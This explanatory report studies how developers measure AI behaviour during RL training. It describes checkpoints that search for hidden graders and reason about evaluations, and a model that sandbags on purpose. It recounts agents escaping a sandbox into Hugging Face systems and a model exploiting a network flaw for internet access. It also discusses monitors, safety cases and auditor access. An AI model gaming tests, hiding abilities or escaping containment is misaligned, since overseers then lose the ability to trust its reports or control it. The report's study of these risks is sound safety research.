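The checkpoints came from a period of capabilities-only RL, before any safety or alignment training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran them on two groups of tests. Apollo's alignment tests put the model in situations where it could lie, cheat or hold back, and OpenAI's internal capability tests consist of hard engineering tasks. An automated monitor read the model's chain of thought in each attempt and flagged metagaming. The main measure was the share of attempts with at least some such reasoning.

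On the alignment tests, the share in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stretch. The training tasks included no alignment environments, so the model had not been practising on similar tests. The share stayed at zero on the capability tests, but a model may still be thinking about its score on an engineering task even if it never calls the task an alignment test. Metagaming, the broader measure, increased on both groups of tests.

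The reasoning could be quite specific. In one test, the model gets an impossible software task and can falsely claim to have finished it. A late checkpoint's reasoning covered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and whether they would catch its workaround. In another test, the model answers a survey privately and then has to give a safety board a copy. Its reasoning covered whether a hidden check would compare the two. The model also increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

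In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention graders, but it can't explain the rise in this test.

Awareness also depended on what the model stood to gain from it. In one alignment test, the model is given ordinary knowledge questions and told that it is being evaluated and that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. In a control version, a score below the threshold blocks deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only when a high score would block deployment. A developer therefore can't measure a checkpoint's awareness once and apply the same correction to every test.

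More metagaming was not consistently associated with better or worse behaviour. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended about where it began. The rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low throughout. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often the model reasoned about grading, but not how much this raised or lowered its capability scores. The rise in such reasoning is therefore a reason to check a gain in score, but it is not evidence that the gain is false.

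The detailed results cover one part of one run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that more recent RL runs also showed increasing metagaming, but they give no figures. Metagaming was still common in the released o3 in some tests. Between the end of that part of the run and o3's release, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of attempts at the impossible software task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% on the knowledge questions. These changes include the effect of later safety training, so they can't be attributed to capabilities-focused RL.

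### Reading the model's reasoning

All these percentages are based only on what the model wrote. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts at the end of the capabilities stretch to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or to think about oversight without mentioning it. According to OpenAI, researchers were still working on ways to distinguish these possibilities.

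Early in the run, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more often to refer to something that observed or graded it from outside the scenario. It also used "Redwood", apparently from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for many things related to evaluation, deception or alignment. Finding these terms took a lot of manual reading.

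This drift can distort comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose 10% of the week-three checkpoint's attempts involve metagaming, and a monitor catches 80% of those. By week six the rate has doubled to 20%, but the model's vocabulary has changed and the monitor catches only 40% of the attempts that involve metagaming. The measured rate is 8% for both checkpoints. Someone should therefore read a sample of attempts from each checkpoint, including some the monitor did not flag, and run any improved monitor on the older checkpoint's saved attempts too.

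In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) argues that the problem comes from the training method. He proves that RL with automatically checked answers puts no limit on how far the language of a model's reasoning can drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. In his experiments, drift appeared when RL trained a model on new reasoning tasks, where the base model couldn't already produce the target behaviour. If this holds for frontier models, their reasoning becomes hardest to read when RL is adding a new ability rather than bringing out an existing one. Koller also proves that any limit on the drift limits the expected reward. A developer would then have to choose between a more capable model and one whose reasoning is easier to monitor, though the proof doesn't show how large the loss would be in practice.

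Even when a model's reasoning is legible, it may not explain the model's decision. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen describes models that explore one idea, go back and try another, and then settle on an action for no clear reason. He also describes models that realise an action probably isn't what people wanted, then argue themselves into it because they expect it to score well. An evaluator can find support in such reasoning for either an innocent or a guilty interpretation.

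Comparing behaviour under different incentives relies less on what the model writes. In a method called contrastive belief updates, Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tune each of several checkpoints from an RL run on made-up documents that describe what the model's grader favours and what some other authority, such as users or the law, favours. They then check which one the model follows. If later checkpoints follow the grader more often, RL has probably shifted the model towards pursuing whatever produces its reward rather than the intended task.

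The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after this kind of RL, and did not find it. *Physics of RL* offers a possible reason. In its mathematical toy model, training on more varied tasks is more likely to make reasoning about reward dominant, even if such reasoning was very rare at the start, because working out what the grader rewards may help on every task, while a trick for one kind of task helps only on that kind. If so, small open models trained on a few kinds of task may be a poor guide to production runs with dozens of environments. The toy model needs testing on real runs before anyone relies on it.

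### Deliberate underperformance

In the sandbagging test, the model is told that a high score on knowledge questions will block its deployment. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of attempts, up from 1.7% at the end of the capabilities stretch of training. If a model would otherwise answer 80% of the questions correctly, and attempts in which it holds back count as wrong, this change alone would lower its score from about 79% to 71%. The effect is likely to be smaller in ordinary capability tests, where the model isn't told that a good result will have unwelcome consequences. But a model that has read about AI safety policies could suspect such consequences anyway.

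A tester can distinguish a model that holds back from one that lacks the ability by giving it the same questions twice, saying once that a high score would block its deployment and once that a low score would. A model that lacks the ability should do about equally badly both times. A model that scores well only when a low score would block its deployment could have done better the other time. The comparison fails if the model recognises what the tester is looking for or believes neither description.

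Holding back during training could be more serious, because it might keep an ability from developing or stop the developer from changing the model's behaviour. To do this deliberately, a model has to reason about how its actions will affect its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports examples of such reasoning from ordinary tests that mentioned neither training nor future models. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. In these examples, it seemed to think its developer wanted the goals it was protecting, but a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to protect those.

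RL works against underperformance if the model sometimes tries. Suppose a model could solve a type of task 60% of the time but tries on only 2% of its samples, so it succeeds on 1.2%. About 9% of groups of eight samples would then contain a success. Each success makes trying more likely, so the success rate would soon climb. If the model tries on only one sample in 10,000, just one group in about 2,000 contains a success, and the model could go on holding back for most of a run. Its reward curve would look much like the plateau that comes before a sudden gain. When the model did start trying, the developer might mistake the jump for a new ability.

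Further training is also the most direct way to look for a hidden ability. In the usual experiment, researchers train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then fine-tune it without the password and see how much of its performance returns. Fine-tuning on correct solutions has generally recovered most of it, often with few examples. Recovery is less dependable when the solutions are poor or when the model has to find the successful behaviour through RL. Because researchers trained these models to hide an ability, the results may overstate how well fine-tuning would work on a capable model that hides one for its own reasons.

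The developer also has to rule out that the extra training taught the ability. Suppose the week-three and week-six checkpoints both score 20% on a set of tasks. After both are fine-tuned on the same 200 solutions, the older one scores 25% and the newer one 60%. The newer checkpoint clearly had some advantage before the fine-tuning, but it may have been able to learn faster without having hidden anything. If its score rose sharply after fine-tuning on solutions to a different and much easier kind of task, that would be stronger evidence of hiding, because those solutions could teach it little about the hard tasks.

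### Tests built from real usage

Artificial tests contain many clues that they are tests. The situation may be too dramatic, the files too tidy or the temptation too obvious. Removing these clues one at a time doesn't solve the problem for long if each new checkpoint has learned to detect others. OpenAI's "production evaluations" start from real use instead. The basic method is to remove one of the earlier model's replies from a past conversation and have the new checkpoint write a replacement, which a grader then checks for misbehaviour.

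Everything in the checkpoint's input comes from a real exchange, so little in it suggests a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found very little metagaming in real use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures come from different models and count different things, so they can't be compared with each other, or directly with o3's rates of up to 62% on single alignment tests. Still, the gap between real use and the alignment tests is so large that the type of test probably accounts for much of it.

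Fixed conversations also make checkpoints easier to compare than live traffic does, because the requests in live traffic change along with the model. A developer can give the week-three and week-six checkpoints the same 10,000 conversations and compare their replies one by one. However, the developer would have to generate about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, misbehaviour that occurs in one reply in 10,000.

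The method is better for measuring tendencies than capabilities, because most people's requests are well within a frontier model's reach and rarely come with an answer that a program can check. Serious misuse may be too rare to appear in the traffic. An older model wrote the earlier turns, so the checkpoint being tested may have to continue from choices it wouldn't have made. Agent tasks are even harder to use, because the developer has to recreate the files, websites and other tools that the original agent used. If these imitations return slightly wrong results, the model may be able to tell that it is being tested.

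Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that developers often turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests, then train models to do better on them. This can select for a model that behaves well only where it expects to be watched, because misbehaviour that nobody catches never becomes a test. Conversations used this way are no longer a fair sample of normal use, so developers should keep a separate set out of training.

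### Why traits spread during training

Neither metagaming nor holding back was a goal of capabilities training. To predict whether a longer run will make them more common, a developer needs to know why training changes how often they occur. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is a property of the model's behaviour that can become more or less common. The framework quantifies the training pressures on a trait, so that researchers can measure and compare explanations they have mostly argued about in words. A developer who knew which pressure was making a bad trait more common could remove that pressure instead of training against the trait.

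Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, a related idea, shows the causes in a diagram. In its example, a coding agent is rewarded for the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. Several ways of thinking could earn that reward, including wanting to write good code and wanting to please the grader. Which one the trained model ends up with depends partly on how much reward each earns and partly on how likely the model was to think that way in the first place.

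Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this kind of selection into an equation. It turns out to be the Price equation, with which biologists track a trait's average level across generations:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

T is the average level of the trait over the model's possible outputs, and s is how strongly one output shows it, for example 1 if the model looks for a grader and 0 if it doesn't. For each output, ω is its probability after the update divided by its probability before. The first term, selection, is positive if the update makes outputs with the trait more likely. The second term, transmission, comes from changes in how strongly a given output shows the trait. It is zero when s depends only on the text of the prompt and output.

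Suppose the model looks for a grader in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, so the overall success rate is 42%. One update multiplies the probability of every successful attempt by 1.029 and of every failed one by 0.979. For attempts that look for a grader, the average factor is

0.6 × 1.029 + 0.4 × 0.979 = 1.009

so their share rises from 10% to 10.09%. The covariance gives the same increase, 0.0009. If the advantage persists for 300 updates, the share reaches about 69% and the overall success rate 54%. Looking for a grader needn't have caused any of the successes. It would spread just as fast if it only tended to appear in attempts that succeeded for some other reason, and Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads in this way a hitchhiker.

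One test of the equation used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and each run lasted only 100 updates. After training, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. A hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so following hints increased the reward during training even though it wasn't rewarded directly. The changes predicted by the equation closely matched the measured ones.

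Predicting the spread before the run would be more useful to a developer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts this for 318 post-training runs. It combines a behaviour's starting rate, measured after supervised fine-tuning, with its selective advantage. The selective advantage is how many standard deviations the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives within a group of attempts. In the grader example, it is 0.2 / 0.49, or about 0.4. The combination predicted changes during RL more accurately than the starting rate alone, and also predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

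Selection during training multiplies a trait's odds, so the final rate depends on the starting rate. When o3's awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, the odds grew about thirteenfold. The same growth would have raised a starting rate of 0.2% to only about 2.5%. A developer who finds a trait in one attempt in 500 before the training run therefore has some warning, but a test of 100 attempts would probably miss it.

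The Price equation holds for any update, whatever caused it, so a close match between forecast and result shows that the researchers measured the change accurately, not that reward produced it. In the o3 study, the awareness appeared on alignment tests while the reward came from other tasks, so measuring rewards on the training tasks would not by itself have predicted how far the habit would carry over to those tests. Defining a trait by particular words also causes problems, because their meaning can change during a run, as the meaning of "watchers" did. To find the cause, a developer could train two copies from the same checkpoint, change one suspected pressure in one of them, such as how often the grader accepts a shortcut, and compare how fast the trait spreads in each.

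## What developers and outside assessors measure during frontier runs

Only the developer can branch a frontier run to see what makes a trait spread, or return to an old checkpoint whenever a test changes. Everyone else relies on what the developer publishes and the access it grants. Developers publish policies that state which results would make them act, and describe some of their tests when they release a model. These documents rarely include scores from successive checkpoints of one run.

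### Testing schedules

The early policies tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted to count better algorithms as extra compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling increasingly dangerous models, called for tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, set a shorter interval. A forum summary, also titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, describes it as at least one round of tests for every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI would first fine-tune the model for dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards.

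If effective compute rises a hundredfold, testing at every doubling requires six rounds of tests, while testing at every fourfold rise requires three. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favours testing at every doubling because models have gained an important ability, learning from examples in the prompt, over a fivefold rise in compute. Another ability might appear within a threefold rise, too quickly for tests at fourfold intervals to catch.

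Both rules are poorly suited to RL. If pretraining uses 80% of a model's compute and RL uses the other 20%, the whole RL run raises the total by only a quarter. If the run lasts ten weeks, it also ends before the three months are up. In that case, neither rule requires any tests during the run unless the developer counts the gains from RL as effective compute.

Anthropic has revised its policy several times since then. Its system card for Claude 4, released with the model in 2025, describes running the same tests on many snapshots during training. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a summary of company plans from that year, describes Anthropic's plan as including an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them. The highest-risk cases go to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

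Google DeepMind's plan, in the same summary, uses alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a response plan for bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review and approve. A small measurement error can prevent such an alert. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 50%, a checkpoint's true rate is 52%, and the test has a standard error of 3 points. One test in four would give no alert. If the harness also lowers every score by 5 points, about five tests in six would give none.

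METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that they typically place tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. "During training" could mean any number of tests. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During training, OpenAI also tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The common limits that Pachocki proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* would add a trigger that a model could reach in pretraining, before RL begins.

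### What a result obliges OpenAI to do

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High model as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open up unprecedented new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* bars OpenAI from deploying a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

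When a test is run therefore matters more at the Critical level than at High. If a model reaches High in week three and OpenAI finds out in week six, the company can still meet its commitment by adding safeguards before release. If the model instead reaches Critical in week three, by then it has trained for three weeks without the protections the framework requires.

In 2025, some abilities that could distort the tests had no established tests of their own. OpenAI was still developing evaluations for sandbagging and long-range autonomy, which it listed as research categories. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, applies to externally deployed models and, for the risk that a model gets around oversight, to some internal ones. It may not apply to a checkpoint that nobody uses outside the training run, although the Preparedness Framework still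 does.

### GPT-6 Astra by date

The best-documented capability finding during frontier development concerns GPT-6 Astra. Press accounts often confuse it with an overlapping security incident that did not involve Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

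| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | New evaluations and expert assessments |
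| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in RL on its latest models meant for deployment, and said its largest planned RL run was still on hold | The incident, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its research |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity | Further evaluations and expert assessments |

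OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company reached its August conclusion the night before publication, based on evaluations from the preceding few days. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

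OpenAI's two later posts explain the pause somewhat differently. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, gives both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. *Path to Astra* (2026), from 1 September, says the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. Neither post says when the pause began, so it may have started before the Astra finding. OpenAI kept the large run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence of alignment and raised the security requirements for its training environment.

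The pause is therefore poor evidence that a capability score can stop a frontier run. OpenAI does say clearly that the finding led it to require the strictest isolation for Astra workloads and, from 7 August, to monitor all use of Astra with tools. Before that, it required this monitoring only for RL training and evaluations with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored.

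Stopping code execution for security reasons also makes capabilities harder to measure, because tests of software and cyber skills need the model to run code. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first and continued smaller-scale training and evaluations while the large run was paused. It has not published how many capability tests the restrictions delayed.

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a flaw in the network configuration to gain limited internet access. This led to a later pause, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic had responded to OpenAI's August announcement by saying that its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*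 (2026). Anthropic's claim about its safeguards doesn't indicate how capable its models were.

### The published evidence on Astra

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the answers had leaked into training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test with far fewer output tokens, and it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

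The newer test reduces the risk of leaks, but 20 vulnerabilities in one program are a small sample. If a model attempted each once and exploited 15, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 53% to 89%. OpenAI will also have to replace the test once it trains later checkpoints on data that covers these bugs.

Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because a model can't have memorised flaws that nobody had discovered. But the threshold refers to many systems, and the post describes only a few. OpenAI relied on expert judgement to decide that these successes would extend to many others, and it presents the designation as a conclusion from all the evidence.

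According to the same post, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks alongside tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The post doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 50, Astra's true rate could still be about 6%, and if there were 500, about 0.6%.

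The three posts compare Astra with Sol but give no scores for successive Astra checkpoints, so they don't show how Astra's abilities changed during training. They also don't specify which checkpoint produced the August results or when OpenAI had last run the same tests. OpenAI could show when the ability appeared by running the September tests on saved checkpoints and publishing the scores.

The delay between the finding and the designation is easier to defend. OpenAI began applying stricter controls when it could no longer rule out Critical capability, 25 days before it concluded that Astra had it. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published at Astra's release, lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints among the protections it added. Waiting for proof would have left the model less protected for those 25 days. However, if the alarm had been false, acting early would have delayed the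 same work unnecessarily.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal form of this documentation as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, in which a developer sets out a reasoned argument, open to challenge, that the risk of using a system for a particular purpose is low enough to accept. OpenAI says that meeting the standard of aviation or nuclear power is an aspiration, because new and unexpected properties emerge at each new level of AI capability.

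The proposal moves the decision from deployment to training. Continuing a run is harder to justify than deploying an existing model, because the argument has to cover checkpoints that nobody has trained yet. If reviewers approve a run in week three based on that week's tests, the model may have new abilities by week six. A developer could limit this risk by making each approval expire after a set number of updates, or as soon as a capability score rises by more than a stated amount.

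OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they apply only to RL training, not to later use of the model. Under the guidelines, developers should have agents and people check the training tasks for exploitable flaws, and should penalise attempts to hack the tasks. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for blocking the run. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks could learn to hide its thinking.

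OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes that hold them, after a safety analysis. This containment measure also tests the model's capability. A failed attack shows only that one checkpoint didn't escape given the effort the testers put in, so the developer has to repeat the attack as the model improves.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a review in which someone outside the training team would look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team would have to answer the report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The developer would also need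 a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem might invalidate the safety case.

OpenAI said it was already implementing these measures and expected them to change. The reviewers all work for the company that wants the run to continue, but the guidelines also call for auditors to have enough access to check the case. How much protection the vetoes give depends on whether anyone uses them, which outsiders would know only if OpenAI published the decisions.

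### Testing until the model passes

A developer who has to satisfy a safety case will naturally fix whatever failed and test again. Nostalgebraist, who writes about AI, objected to this practice after reading the Claude 4 system card. Anthropic used test results from snapshots of the model to guide training, and nostalgebraist inferred an unwritten rule that training continues until the model passes enough of the tests. Any model released under such a rule will have passed, so its results can't show whether it is well aligned, behaves well only in situations like the tests, or is capable enough to recognise tests and hide its aims.

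Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint biases its score upward, even if the developer changes nothing. Suppose 20 equally good checkpoints are each tested once, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 20 draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top checkpoint looks about 3.7 points better than it is. If the checkpoints also truly differ, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer is about 5.3 points above the average score but only about 2.6 points better than the average checkpoint. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh tasks removes this bias.

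Repeated attempts at a pass/fail test weaken the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a sound model passes 95% of the time and an unsound one 20%, and the developer thinks the two equally likely beforehand. After a single test, a pass raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to about 83%. Now suppose the developer makes a small change after every failure and tests again, up to ten times. If the changes don't affect whether the model is sound and the results are independent, an unsound model will pass at least once 89% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model is sound only to about 53%.

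Training directly on the failures can make this worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of all situations, and a test of 100 situations finds ten of them. The developer trains the model until it behaves well in those ten. The test now shows no misbehaviour, whether the model has learned to behave better in general or only memorised the ten exceptions. A test of 100 new situations would almost certainly expose memorisation, because a model that still misbehaves 10% of the time has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing. If the rate had fallen to 1%, the new test would find no misbehaviour about 37% of the time.

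Anthropic staff who had helped write the Claude 4 assessment disputed the description. They said they had not iterated very hard against their alignment tests, and that their red-teamers changed tactics as the model changed instead of repeating a fixed list. One of them conceded that a developer could still iterate until its best red-teamers find nothing. The team also tracked which tests had influenced training and gave more weight to those that had not, though it did not strictly separate the two groups.

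They also argued that early snapshots provide evidence that the final model can't. A model that was learning to deceive would probably make visible mistakes before it became skilled. If each of 20 checkpoints had an independent 10% chance of a visible slip, the chance of seeing at least one would be 88%. Successive checkpoints share most of what they have learned, so the real chance could be much lower. The argument is also weaker for a model that already recognises tests well when the run starts.

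The most important reply was that Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4 relied on the model being too limited to cause a catastrophe and on safeguards against misuse, not on the alignment assessment. This was a reasonable position in 2025, but it depends on the capability tests and stops working for a model that shows dangerous capabilities on them. OpenAI can't argue that Astra lacks dangerous cyber skills, so it has to depend on safeguards and on evidence about the model's behaviour. The objection applies directly to OpenAI's test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to improve Astra's safeguards.

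Developers could keep some tests sealed until they have chosen a checkpoint. A sealed test gives an unbiased result only once. If the model fails and the developer uses the details to fix it, the test has become part of training, and the developer needs a new one to evaluate the model again. Outsiders could write and hold these tests, which would prevent the developer from looking early. Outsiders would still need to know how many checkpoints the developer had tried.

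The direction of the bias in a capability score depends on what the developer selects for. In the 20-checkpoint example, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest score on a dangerous skill would understate that skill by the same 3.7 points.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to a finished model can rerun a benchmark with a different harness to check the developer's final score for mistakes. Rerunning it doesn't show what happened during training, or whether the developer chose the released checkpoint because it did well on the same benchmark. It also happens late. OpenAI's long-running model showed failures in internal use that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, and an evaluator with access to only the finished product could not have warned anyone about them.

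Some assessors get access before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI supplied a guide to its harness and answered questions about risk. This access helps assessors tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused, or was poorly elicited. But a final checkpoint alone doesn't show how capabilities changed during training. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

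An assessor with access to several checkpoints can make comparisons like the one AISI made with Mythos Preview, but needs the run's records to explain any difference. Training rollouts would show whether the model had learned the grader's format or found a shortcut. The task mix and its changes would help explain a sudden gain, and a list of all the tests the developer had run would show how much selection there had been.

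OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about safety-critical capabilities or to add evidence to them. In a trial of deeper access from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices, where they could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort on devices that stayed in the building.

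METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

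### The agreements of November 2026

In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four firms may see checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

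METR's assignment comes closest to measurement during a production run. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Mowshowitz, who quotes the agreements at length, reports that METR can sample relevant checkpoints and read monitoring records and rollouts from training and evaluation. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on an agreement about what the assessment will cover.

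Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims:

- training did not reward subversion
- demanding tests don't bring it out
- models have not attempted it in internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training. Goodfire will study models' internal activity to help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings.

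These assignments mainly concern alignment and safeguards, and none requires the assessor to report how a model's capabilities changed from one checkpoint to the next. METR will have much of the material for such a study, because the checkpoints and rollouts that show misbehaviour also show which tasks the model could do. The study would need a different scope and many more test runs. Apollo's work could help interpret capability scores if Apollo finds that training rewarded models for deliberately underperforming or deceiving graders.

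OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement it signed in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access is much less than Altman promised. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. He also points out that nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

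Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access, even after Altman's public promise. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called the METR project extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The company says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard terms yet.

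Confidentiality is a legitimate concern, since someone who sees a whole training run could take its methods to a competitor. But logs may not record why engineers changed a grader or dropped a group of tasks partway through the run. If limits on whom assessors can talk to keep them from learning the reason, they could misread the gain that followed.

Publication is also restricted. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include the checkpoints of most interest.

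Redactions can also remove capability measurements. METR has examined Anthropic too, and Calvin suspects that the unredacted report contains the company's log-perplexity scores, though he has no inside information. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz calls on Anthropic to publish such scores, but suggests that securities law may prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

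The four assessments had produced no published findings by late November 2026. If Apollo's four months began when the agreement was signed, its team will finish in mid-March 2027. After the first six weeks, Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would see more models and learn how alignment test results affect release decisions.
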